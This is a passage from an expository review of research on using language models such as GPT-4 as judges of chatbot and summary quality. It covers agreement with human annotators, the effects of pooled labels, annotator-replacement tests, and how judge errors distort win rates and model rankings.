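The 2023 study does not measure how well GPT-4 judges the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers. Results on summaries are a poor substitute, because a judge can check a summary against the whole post but often has to know the facts already to assess a chatbot's answer. The dialogue prompt also has no equivalent of the concise wording, which the researchers had found GPT-4 needed for summaries.

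The appendix contains four sample verdicts on dialogue, and three of them are questionable:

- A user asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. The DPO policy's response describes African Americans as the dominant racial group in the United States at the time, and runs on until it hits the length limit. The response from the dataset asks what the user wants to write about. GPT-4 preferred the DPO response for its detail.
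- A user asks what 7 plus 2 is. The DPO policy correctly answers nine, then rambles about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The response from the dataset is "11". GPT-4 chose 11 and called it direct and accurate.
- A user wants the home address of the businessman J.B. Pritzker. The DPO policy refuses, and the response from the dataset gives some background on him without an address. GPT-4 chose the refusal because it stressed privacy, although the prompt mentions only helpfulness.

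In the fourth example, GPT-4 rightly preferred a short answer about Pearl Harbor to a long, partly invented account of how the United States entered the Second World War. The authors chose these examples as illustrations and pointed out the arithmetic error themselves, so the examples don't show how often GPT-4 goes wrong. The "11" does show a weakness in the baseline, since a policy can lose to a stored response that is false.

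More recent judge prompts for Anthropic's data often cover more than helpfulness. The one in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* also lists honesty, safety and clarity. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (November 2026) uses the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness on 500 prompts, still in the format of a brief comparison followed by a verdict. The results of a human check of the original dialogue prompt would not apply to these newer prompts without further testing.

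### Later human comparisons of DPO and PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran such a check a year after the DPO paper, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They trained models with both methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses to 100 queries, using the DPO paper's dialogue prompt. It saw each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. Four people also evaluated each pair.

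| | PPO wins | Ties | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| Humans | 45 | 26 | 29 |

The totals are close: with ties counted as half a win, PPO scores 56% with GPT-4 as judge and 58% with humans. However, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on only 60% of the verdicts. With ties as a third option, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.39, similar to the values on the DPO pairs in 2023. Xu and colleagues did not report how often the four people agreed with each other, so the 60% can't be compared with agreement between humans. The sample is also small. PPO's lead of 16 wins among humans has a standard error of about 8, and its lead of 12 with GPT-4 is even less certain.

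This result favours PPO and the 2023 volunteers favoured DPO, but the two studies don't contradict each other. The studies used different tasks and base models, and Xu and colleagues had improved PPO's scores with much larger training batches and other changes. They also tested an iterative version of DPO, which trains on the policy's own responses as labelled by a reward model. PPO led that version by 8 wins according to GPT-4 and by 5 according to humans, and neither lead is distinguishable from zero.

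In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked human raters to pick the best of four summaries of Reddit posts. The raters picked standard DPO 7% of the time and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally uses PPO, 6% of the time. They picked the paper's own online variant of DPO, in which a language model labels new responses during training, 58% of the time. Because raters chose only their favorite of the four, standard DPO and reinforcement learning could still differ in a direct comparison, but there is no sign of a large gap.

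*HAEPO* (2025) reports human ratings of Reddit summaries from two small models. The summaries averaged 3.5 and 3.7 with DPO, and 3.9 and 4.0 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method related to PPO. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the ratings varied by as much as 1.2 points around those averages and GRPO's reward came from a formula based on similarity and length instead of human preferences. None of these later comparisons reproduced DPO's lead over PPO among the Stanford volunteers.

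## Does matching human agreement make GPT-4 as good as a human annotator?

Matching human agreement does not by itself make GPT-4 as good a judge as a human annotator, because the rate at which people agree with each other depends on how researchers pool the human labels, which items they include and whom they recruit. The main 2023 studies compared GPT-4 with humans on the same basis, so they give some support for treating it as another annotator of the kind they recruited. Stricter tests since then have given mixed results.

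### Pooled labels flatter the judge

Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each annotator picks it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Now let three annotators vote. The majority is right when at least two of them are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with this majority in

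0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 0.74

of comparisons. The judge is exactly as accurate as each annotator, yet a researcher who set its 74% beside the annotators' 68% would conclude that it was better. The extra six points come from the pooled label, in which some individual mistakes have cancelled out. With five voters the judge's figure rises to 77%, and with a very large panel it approaches 80%. Even a judge that was right only 73% of the time would agree with the majority of three on 68% of comparisons, and so would look as good as a person.

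A fair comparison scores a person against the pooled label too. Someone who is right 80% of the time, and whose vote didn't count toward that label, also matches it 74% of the time. The person must be outside the vote because one of the three voters differs from the majority only when both others choose the other response, which happens 16% of the time. That voter therefore agrees with the majority 84% of the time, and an equally accurate judge would look ten points worse.

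The three main 2023 studies avoided this mistake. Zheng and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues measured agreement between individual judges throughout, while Dubois and colleagues scored both their simulated annotators (65%) and a held-out crowdworker (66%) against the majority vote of three. If the simple model above holds, crowdworkers who match the majority 66% of the time match each other only about 62% of the time. Comparing the simulated annotators' 65% with that 62% would have made them look three points better than humans instead of one point worse.

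QLoRA scored GPT-4 against the majority vote of human annotators, so its kappa of 0.25 can't be fairly compared with agreement rates between individuals. Using a majority vote favours GPT-4, so its agreement with a single annotator would, if anything, be even lower.

### A fairer baseline

Later researchers have been less careful. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper on commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes in code. That paper correlated GPT-4's scores with the average ratings of six people, found the result close to the correlations between pairs of people, and took this as evidence that GPT-4 performed about as well as a person.

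He and colleagues re-analysed the 400 human-written messages from that paper, together with 1,163 code summaries that had three ratings each and 124 pieces of Java code that nine students had rated for readability. For each dataset, they took the judge the original researchers had found best and compared its scores with the median human rating. They then held out each rater in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, works like kappa but treats ratings that are close together on the scale as a smaller disagreement.

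| What people rated | Judge | Human raters with each other | Held-out human and pooled label | Judge and pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: what changed | GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Java summaries: content | GPT-4-turbo | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Python summaries: content | GPT-4-turbo | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Code readability | Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

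When judging how well a message explains the reason for a change, GPT-4 looks better than people in the unfair comparison (0.75 against 0.69) but slightly worse in the fair one (0.75 against 0.78). Mistral Large also goes from ahead to behind on readability, though the deficit could be due to chance. GPT-4-turbo also did worse than people on the conciseness and fluency of summaries, so the judge was behind in all nine overall comparisons. The newer models that He and colleagues tried did not consistently do better.

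The fair comparison still gives the judge a small advantage, because the judge is compared with the median of the whole panel, while each held-out person is compared with the median of a panel with one fewer rater. To check the result without pooling, the researchers also compared the judge with individual raters. All nine gaps again favoured people, and each was within 0.07 of the gap in the pooled comparison.

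How far below human level were these judges? He and colleagues constructed a score on which 0 is random scoring and 1 is the agreement of individual human raters with each other:

score = Σ w(D_random − D_judge) / Σ w(D_random − D_human)

D_human is the average distance between people's ratings of an item, and D_random is the average distance between those ratings and a random scorer's. The item's weight w is D_random − D_human, or zero if that is negative, so items count for more when people agree on them. For example, if three people rate an item 1, 3 and 5, their ratings are 2.67 points apart on average. A scorer picking uniformly at random from 1 to 5 would be only 1.73 points away from those ratings on average, so the item gets zero weight. GPT-4 scored 0.75 on what a commit message says changed and 0.87 on why it changed. GPT-4-turbo scored between 0.29 and 0.66 on the code summaries.

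These are ratings of code and its documentation. The arithmetic of pooling also applies to choosing the more helpful of two chatbot responses, but the numbers are weak evidence of how GPT-4 would compare with people at that task.

### Disputed items

Some judges beat the held-out human on the items that people disputed most, even in the fair comparison. On the few code summaries that had received three different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out human's was close to zero. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4-turbo judges hard cases better than people do.

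Because of how items are selected, even a judge with no skill can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. If a study keeps only the comparisons on which two annotators chose different responses, the annotators never agree with each other, while a coin toss agrees with each of them half the time. The coin looks better because the items were selected for disagreement between the annotators, regardless of how the coin landed.

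He and colleagues tested this explanation by holding out one human rater and scoring that person as the judge. They called a summary disputed if the other two raters disagreed about it. The human judge had an apparent lead of 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries, against the same two raters, was only 0.26 and 0.30.

The results for commit messages were similar. Where people's ratings of the explanation differed by two points or more, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the human raters. A held-out human's agreement with the pooled label was 0.57. When the researchers used three of the six raters to pick the disputed messages and the other three to score them, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03.

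Two years earlier, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, had recommended splitting items by how certain people were about them, instead of reporting one overall figure. They showed with simulated data that even a random labeller can seem to match people if enough of the items are uncertain. In one real dataset, five people had decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The agreement of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, with the majority label looked as good as agreement between people overall, but not on the items where people were unanimous:

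| Items | Share of dataset | Alpha between people | Alpha, Claude and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Splitting the items is useful, but the human scores can mislead. People score 1.00 on unanimous items only because the researchers chose items on which they were unanimous, which is the same selection effect in the other direction. A new person would sometimes disagree with the panel. When He and colleagues held out one rater and used the others to decide which commit messages were unanimous, the held-out rater's alpha was 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 still scored significantly lower on both, so selection didn't explain the whole shortfall there.

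Elangovan and colleagues also split the MT-Bench votes, which are the closest of these data to a test of helpfulness. They used GPT-4's original verdicts from 2023 and the items with at least three human votes. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the same verdict as the human majority, with ties allowed:

| Models compared | All items | Items on which people were unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 77% of 52 | 85% of 26 |
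| Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 | 69% of 36 | 57% of 14 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 61% of 38 | 91% of 11 |

In total, GPT-4 matched a unanimous human verdict on about 40 of 51 items, or 78%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 90%. By comparison, in the simple model with annotators who are right 80% of the time, a new annotator would match a unanimous panel of three on 79% of items. Real unanimous items are probably easier than average, so a real person would probably do better than that. We can't tell whether GPT-4 was worse than a human annotator on these 51 items, because there was no held-out human to compare it with.

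### Who the annotators are

A judge can also agree closely with one group of people and hardly at all with another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, as a judge on 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems about 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

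| Correlation with | Experts' average | Crowdworkers' average |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| One member of the same panel, held out | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| The experts' average | – | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The crowdworkers' ratings were statistically reliable but useless for deciding which system wrote better summaries. The crowdworkers predicted one another's ratings too well to have been clicking at random, but they were consistent about something that neither the experts nor the judge measured. The news article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in their ratings, while the system that wrote the summary explained about 1%, no more than chance would produce. For the experts, the system explained 18% to 34%.

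More capable judges did not agree more with the crowdworkers. As Narayanan moved from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one 64 times larger, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

The two panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. The experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Inter-annotator agreement therefore depends partly on the procedure, and a judge is held to a higher standard if the people it has to match have seen one another's scores. Narayanan could not separate the effects of expertise and procedure, and the study covers one dataset and one family of judges.

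A claim that GPT-4 agrees with humans is incomplete without a description of those humans. MT-Bench's graduate students, AlpacaFarm's screened crowdworkers and the computer scientists who volunteered for the DPO study may have wanted different things from a response. Agreement with any of these groups does not show that GPT-4 would agree with the users of a finished chatbot.

### A test for replacing annotators

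None of the agreement figures comes with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that ends in a yes or no. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For pairwise comparisons it works as follows:

1. The annotators and the judge label the same randomly chosen items.
2. The researcher holds out one annotator. On each item, the judge's score is the share of the remaining annotators who made the same choice as the judge, and the held-out annotator's score is the share who made the same choice as that person.
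3. The researcher counts how often the judge scored at least as high as the person, and how often the person scored at least as high as the judge. Equal scores count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε (epsilon), for the judge's lower cost.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for every annotator and adjusts for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators in this way.

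Suppose the judge scores higher than a held-out annotator on 12 of 100 items, lower on 18, and the same on 70. The judge is at least as good on 82 items and the annotator on 88, so the judge is 6 points behind. With ε at 0.2, the judge has to be less than 20 points behind, and it passes (p ≈ 0.006). With ε at 0.1, the limit is 10 points, and the judge fails (p ≈ 0.23) because 100 items are too few to rule out a true deficit that large.

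The choice of ε therefore matters a great deal. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts are more expensive. A judge that passes may still be worse than the people it replaces, within the margin the researcher has agreed to accept. A researcher could also make the test easier to pass by recruiting careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask users of the test to report inter-annotator agreement as well.

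They tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. There, with the plain prompt, no model beat any of the three annotators, even at an ε of 0.2. GPT-4o did best when told to reason step by step, but still beat only 40% of annotators on average, short of the required half. They did not test the original GPT-4.

Researchers often cite MT-Bench as evidence that model judges work, so this result is awkward, but it is weaker evidence against such judges than it sounds. The MT-Bench sample had only about two annotators per item, so with one held out, the judge's score usually depended on a single remaining person. Calderon and colleagues themselves consider two annotators too few for a reliable result. Their test is also hard to pass when annotators disagree a lot, as they did here. A failed test means that the data do not justify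 replacing human annotators with the judge, but it does not show that the judge is worse than a person.

A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), suits crowdsourced data better because it does not need the same people to label every item. It draws several human labels for each item and replaces one with the judge's. It then checks whether agreement in the mixed group falls no more than an allowed margin below agreement in the all-human group. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the trials on real data, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

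### When either answer is acceptable

These tests all treat one label as an annotator's full opinion. But sometimes an annotator thinks either response could reasonably count as more helpful, perhaps because one is more thorough and the other is easier to follow, and picks one only because the form requires a choice.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, distinguish a forced choice, in which the annotator must pick one answer, from a response set, which lists every answer the annotator considers reasonable. They prove that forced choices alone aren't enough to determine the response sets. Suppose 60 out of 100 people choose response A and 40 choose B. Perhaps everyone firmly prefers the response they chose. Or perhaps 20 firmly prefer A, and the other 80 think either response is fine and split evenly. A judge that picks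 A contradicts 40 people in the first case and nobody in the second, but its agreement rate is 60% in both.

Agreement with human annotators can be a misleading basis for choosing a judge when models and people settle borderline cases differently. A judge might rate both answers acceptable, as the annotators do, and still lose agreement because it tends to pick A where they tend to pick B. Another might gain agreement because it tends to pick the same answer as the annotators in these cases, even though it interprets the question less accurately.

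Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The judge with the best forced-choice agreement performed up to 30% worse in practical decisions than the judge chosen using response sets. In their toxicity example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small was the best at reproducing human decisions about which texts to filter out. The researchers simulated the human response sets because the original annotators had given only forced choices. The experiments therefore show how large the problem could be under plausible assumptions, but not how often it occurs with helpfulness.

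For pairwise comparisons, Guerdan and colleagues first recommend offering a tie and defining when to use it, which takes little effort. Annotators need the definition as well as the option. MT-Bench told them to use ties sparingly, but not what to do when each response was better in its own way. If a clear definition is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues advise collecting response sets. In their experiments, 100 items labelled with both forced choices and response sets were enough to correct most of the error in a larger set of forced choices.

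### Human evaluation has the same limits

Much of this criticism applies to human annotators too. If two people agree on only 65% of comparisons, a researcher who hires one of them gets labels that the other would reverse about a third of the time. Elangovan and colleagues note that recent datasets have started to rely on a single human label per item because consistent labels are hard to obtain. For someone who can afford only one crowdworker per comparison, a judge that does about as well as a held-out crowdworker is a reasonable substitute, and AlpacaFarm's results support this for its simulated annotators.

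Replacing human annotators with a model can even be an improvement. The five crowdworkers' ratings were no use for ranking the 16 summarisation systems, whereas the Qwen judge at least partly reproduced the experts' ratings. On relevance, it correlated with the expert panel about as well as a held-out expert did (0.59 against 0.60). The experts were not necessarily right, but their ratings did distinguish the systems.

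The argument is weaker when the alternative is several people. In the simple model, annotators who are individually right 80% of the time are right 90% of the time as a majority of three and 94% as a majority of five. Asking one judge again adds far less, because a second run will probably repeat the first run's mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times on each item in the dataset of sentence pairs, at a setting meant to make its answers vary, and the alpha between its runs was 0.96, compared with 0.70 between people.

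People also share some mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone, and a larger panel does not remove those. Split votes within a panel can still be a sign that two policies of similar quality are producing much the same responses. A judge that gives nearly the same verdict on every run does not provide that warning.

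## Can GPT-4 agree with people often and still pick the wrong model?

GPT-4 can agree with people on about 80% of comparisons and still pick the wrong model if most of its errors favour the worse one. In published tests, GPT-4 and similar judges have ranked models of very different quality in nearly the same order as people did. They do worse when the models are closely matched, as they usually are when researchers compare fine-tuning methods.

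### How errors change a win rate

Suppose that people and GPT-4 judge the same comparisons between a policy and a baseline, and that everyone has to pick a winner. Let w be the policy's win rate according to people, a the chance that GPT-4 picks the policy when people do, and b the chance that it picks the baseline when people do. GPT-4 then reports this win rate for the policy:

judged win rate = aw + (1 − b)(1 − w)

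The first term covers the wins on which GPT-4 agrees with people, and the second covers the wins it gives the policy by mistake. The agreement rate is aw + b(1 − w). For a policy that people prefer in 58% of comparisons, two judges with almost the same agreement rate can report opposite results:

| Out of 1,000 comparisons | a = b = 0.80 | a = 0.72, b = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's wins according to people | 580 | 580 |
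| Wins lost through GPT-4's errors | 116 | 162 |
| Wins gained through GPT-4's errors | 84 | 50 |
| Policy's wins according to GPT-4 | 548 | 468 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 79% |

With balanced errors (a = b), the policy's win rate falls to about 55%, so it still wins, but by less. With lopsided errors, the rate falls to 47% and the policy loses. Using more prompts would only make this wrong result look more certain. After 1,200 comparisons, the 95% interval around 47% would run from 44% to just under 50%, so a researcher would report that the policy lost.

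When a = b, the formula simplifies to

judged win rate − 0.5 = (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

so a judge that is right more than half the time keeps two models in the right order. The cost is precision. At an agreement rate of 65%, only three tenths of the lead remains, and a human win rate of 58% becomes about 52%. It would take around 1,700 comparisons to distinguish that from 50%, compared with about 150 for the original lead.

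The figures from the DPO paper's human check imply that a was about 0.65 and b about 0.77 with the simple prompt, which reversed the result. They imply values of about 0.68 and 0.65 with the concise prompt, which didn't reverse it.

### How large a lead can errors reverse?

Each disagreement between GPT-4 and people adds one win to the policy's total or takes one away. The policy's win rate under GPT-4 therefore can't differ from its human win rate by more than the share of comparisons on which they disagree. At 79% agreement, the difference is at most 21 points, so a policy that people prefer more than 71% of the time can't lose under GPT-4. If people prefer a policy 58% of the time, agreement would have to be above 92% to guarantee that GPT-4 picks the same winner.

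GPT-4 agrees with people least often when two models are closely matched, which is also when agreement matters most. Zheng and colleagues put the rate at only about 70% for such pairs in MT-Bench. At that rate, if every disagreement favoured the same model, GPT-4 could prefer a model that lost almost 80% of the human comparisons. Real disagreements are rarely that one-sided, but the agreement rate alone can't rule that out.

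### Comparing policies through a common baseline

Researchers who test several policies against the same baseline have some protection from lopsided errors. The formula can be rewritten as

judged win rate = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1)w

which rises with w whenever a + b is more than 1. If a and b are the same for every policy, the policies keep their order, however unequal a and b are. With a = 0.72 and b = 0.88, policies with human win rates of 58% and 54% get 47% and 44%. Both appear to lose to the baseline, but the better one still comes first. If the judge has balanced errors of 0.80 on the weaker policy only, that policy gets 52% and overtakes the better one.

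*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) shows that a judge can make consistent errors and still rank models much as people do. Its judges marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a chance-corrected agreement with people of only 0.66, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking. A program that only checked whether a reference answer appeared in the response reached 0.99. Both ranked the models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did. The researchers compare such a judge to a strict teacher who marks everyone down. The test was easy because trivia questions have right answers and the models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo.

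A judge's errors can also depend on the type of system it is judging. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) tested language models as judges of search results and found that the models favoured search systems built on language models. The bias was large enough that the judges ranked all of those systems above reference systems that people had ranked higher.

### AlpacaFarm's rankings

Dubois and colleagues compared the ranking from their simulated annotators with the ranking from crowdworkers. The Spearman correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that the researchers had not trained themselves. Each model's win rate is against Davinci003, with a standard error of about 1.7 points for most models:

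| Model | Simulated annotators | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| LLaMA 7B, not fine-tuned | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The best-known mismatch, in which crowdworkers put PPO above ChatGPT while simulated annotators put ChatGPT well ahead, probably comes more from the training data than from the judges. The PPO row covers two different models. Crowdworkers judged one trained on human feedback, while the simulated annotators judged one trained on simulated feedback. When crowdworkers judged a PPO model trained on simulated feedback, it won only 43% of comparisons, well below ChatGPT's 52.9%. The PPO model trained on human feedback also led ChatGPT by only 2.2 points among crowdworkers, which is less than the standard error of about 2.4 points.

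The two SFT models give a cleaner test, because neither used preference feedback and both columns describe the same models. Crowdworkers preferred the one trained on 10,000 examples by 3.6 points, while the simulated annotators preferred the other by 2.5. Neither difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. Dubois and colleagues did not consider either mismatch a major mistake, which seems fair. But these are the only neighbouring pairs in the ranking on which the simulated annotators and crowdworkers disagreed, and they barely lower the correlation.

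The table also shows that a judge can exaggerate a lead. ChatGPT beat the smaller SFT model by 9 points among crowdworkers and by 25 among simulated annotators. If a and b had been the same for every model, the gap could only have shrunk, so the simulated annotators' errors must have varied from model to model. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) calls judges that widen the gap between strong and weak models "decisive". A decisive judge is useful if it picks the right winner, but its win rate is a poor estimate of how strongly people prefer one model over another.

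### Two thirds of votes, and nearly the right order

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, provide a larger test, using 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena on 20 popular models. They measured how often each judge matched the human choice, leaving out ties, and how closely its ranking of the 20 models matched the human one. Their judges included GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, and several reward models. These are the results on the full set of votes:

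| Judge | Matched human choice | Rank correlation | Model pairs in the wrong order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.7% | 0.96 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval prompt | 67.1% | 0.93 | 15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 15 |
| A rule based only on length | 59.8% | 0.34 | 67 |

The last column is calculated from Kendall's tau, which, when there are no ties, equals 1 minus twice the share of model pairs in the wrong order. GPT-4o disagreed with people on a third of the votes but put only 7% of the model pairs in the wrong order. Each model took part in about 1,600 comparisons, enough for many individual errors to cancel out.

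In the bottom two rows, the length rule matched people more often than the Skywork reward model did, but its ranking of the models was far worse. A researcher who chose between these two judges by agreement rate would have picked the one that ranks models less accurately. The length rule's errors always favour models that write long responses, so they add up over hundreds of comparisons. Skywork made more errors, but they must have fallen more evenly across the models.

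GPT-4o's errors were not spread perfectly evenly either. When people chose the shorter response, GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt agreed with them only 52.7% of the time, and its rank correlation with the human ranking dropped to 0.53. The lower correlation overstates the problem, because keeping only the votes that shorter responses won also distorts the human ranking.

The agreement rate is the better guide for some purposes. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label training data for DPO and had people compare the resulting policies. A reward model's rate of agreement with individual human votes predicted how well its policy did, while its rank correlation over the 20 models predicted almost nothing. This makes sense because DPO learns from individual preference pairs, usually between responses from the same model, so being able to tell strong models from weak ones helps little.

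### What a high correlation leaves out

Spearman's correlation depends on d, the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, and on n, the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If a judge ranks 20 models correctly except for swapping two neighbours, Σd² is 2 and Spearman's ρ is 0.998. The judge could be consistently wrong about the one pair a researcher cares about and still have an almost perfect correlation. AlpacaFarm's 0.98 is consistent with two such swaps. Dubois and colleagues published human and simulated win rates for ten models, and swapping two separate pairs of neighbours among ten models gives 0.976.

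Adding very weak or very strong models to a ranking makes a high correlation easier to reach. Nearly any judge will put GPT-4 above an untuned LLaMA 7B, and each obvious pair like this counts toward the correlation. Gera and colleagues ranked 63 models and found a Kendall's tau of 0.82 for GPT-4o in its best set-up, which means about 9% of pairs were in the wrong order. If most of those errors are between closely ranked models, the error rate for such pairs is much higher than 9%.

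The differences between models can be small. Frick and colleagues put nine DPO policies, all based on Llama 3.1 8B, on Chatbot Arena, where the policies' human ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the Arena's scale, that 44-point difference means people would prefer the best policy to the worst in only about 56% of comparisons, ignoring ties. Even with an average of 2,032 comparisons per policy, many of the ratings had overlapping 95% intervals.

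Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that errors on close pairs deserve less attention because people disagree about those pairs too, and mixing up two nearly equal items does little damage to a ranking. They simulated judges that all agreed with human choices 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings became much worse as errors moved from close pairs to distant ones. They also had six models rank school texts and student essays, and measured how consistent each model's choices were when the order of the two texts was reversed. Consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of a model's ranking, compared with only 0.25 for consistency on close pairs.

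This is a good argument for someone who wants a rough ranking of many models. It does little to help a researcher who needs to know which of two similar policies is better, because that ranking is a single close pair. Brocai and Becker themselves note that close pairs matter more on leaderboards of similar models.

### Tests on closely matched models

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Progress Illusion* that researchers usually validate judges under substantially different conditions from those in model development, where the models being compared are closer in capability. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this difference in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They had 12 language models judge the responses of 18 others and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Over all 18, the rankings from GPT-4 Turbo's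 pairwise verdicts had correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's on two sets of prompts.

Gao and colleagues then repeated the analysis with only the closer pairs, leaving out any whose human ratings had overlapping 95% intervals. Nearly all the judges did sharply worse. With GPT-4o as judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, Kendall's tau fell by 0.25 when the models were within about 40 Arena points of each other, which means the judge put roughly one more pair in eight in the wrong order. People should prefer the better of two models 40 points apart about 56% of the time, and many fine-tuned policies are about this close to each other. Uncertainty about the human order is unlikely to explain the fall, because the analysis left out the pairs that people could not separate.

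They also found that a judge's accuracy on single comparisons was a poor guide to how well it ranked models. The two measures put the judges in substantially different orders, even when both were based on the same AlpacaFarm responses and human labels.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ran a preregistered test with newer judges. Five models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine leading models from 2025, seeing each pair of responses in both orders. The human reference was the original user's vote, and the study left out votes for a tie. Of the 33 pairs of models in the sample, 23 had a statistically clear human winner. The last column shows how many of those pairs each judge reached a clear conclusion on, and how often it was right:

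| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Model pairs ranked in the other order, of 36 | Clear conclusions that matched people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Flash-Lite picked the human winner on 22 of the 23 pairs, despite a kappa of only 0.30. Agreement can be low because a single vote is a noisy measure of what people prefer, and because the judge can declare ties when the human votes include none. Sonnet's kappa was only slightly lower than Haiku's, but its ranking differed from the human one on three times as many pairs. GPT-6 Luna did no better than chance, even when its conclusions were statistically clear. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, and Han and Kim could not tell whether that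 was the cause.

Collecting more verdicts did not correct the weaker rankings. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair of models. A judge passed on a pair if at least 95% of the samples favoured the model that people preferred. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite passed on 22 of the 23 pairs with a human margin of at least 10 points, while human votes passed on only 15. But Sonnet never passed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge either favoured the other model overall or had a win rate too close to 50% for 100 verdicts to meet the 95% threshold.

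The judges' errors leaned in different directions. Luna scored Anthropic's models 25 points higher on average than voters did, whereas Haiku, Anthropic's own model, scored them 10 points lower. The rank correlations alone would not have revealed this, because with nine models, all the correlations were within the range that randomly placed errors could produce. The results also concern fairly clear differences, where people preferred one model at least 60% of the time, so they probably overstate how well the judges would do at comparing two versions of the same policy.

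Researchers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a second judge. In this study, that caught most of Luna's mistakes. When Luna and Haiku reached the same clear conclusion, they were right on 7 of 8 pairs, but this left the other 15 pairs without an answer. Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong.

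## How do answer order, familiar style and wrong answers change the verdict?

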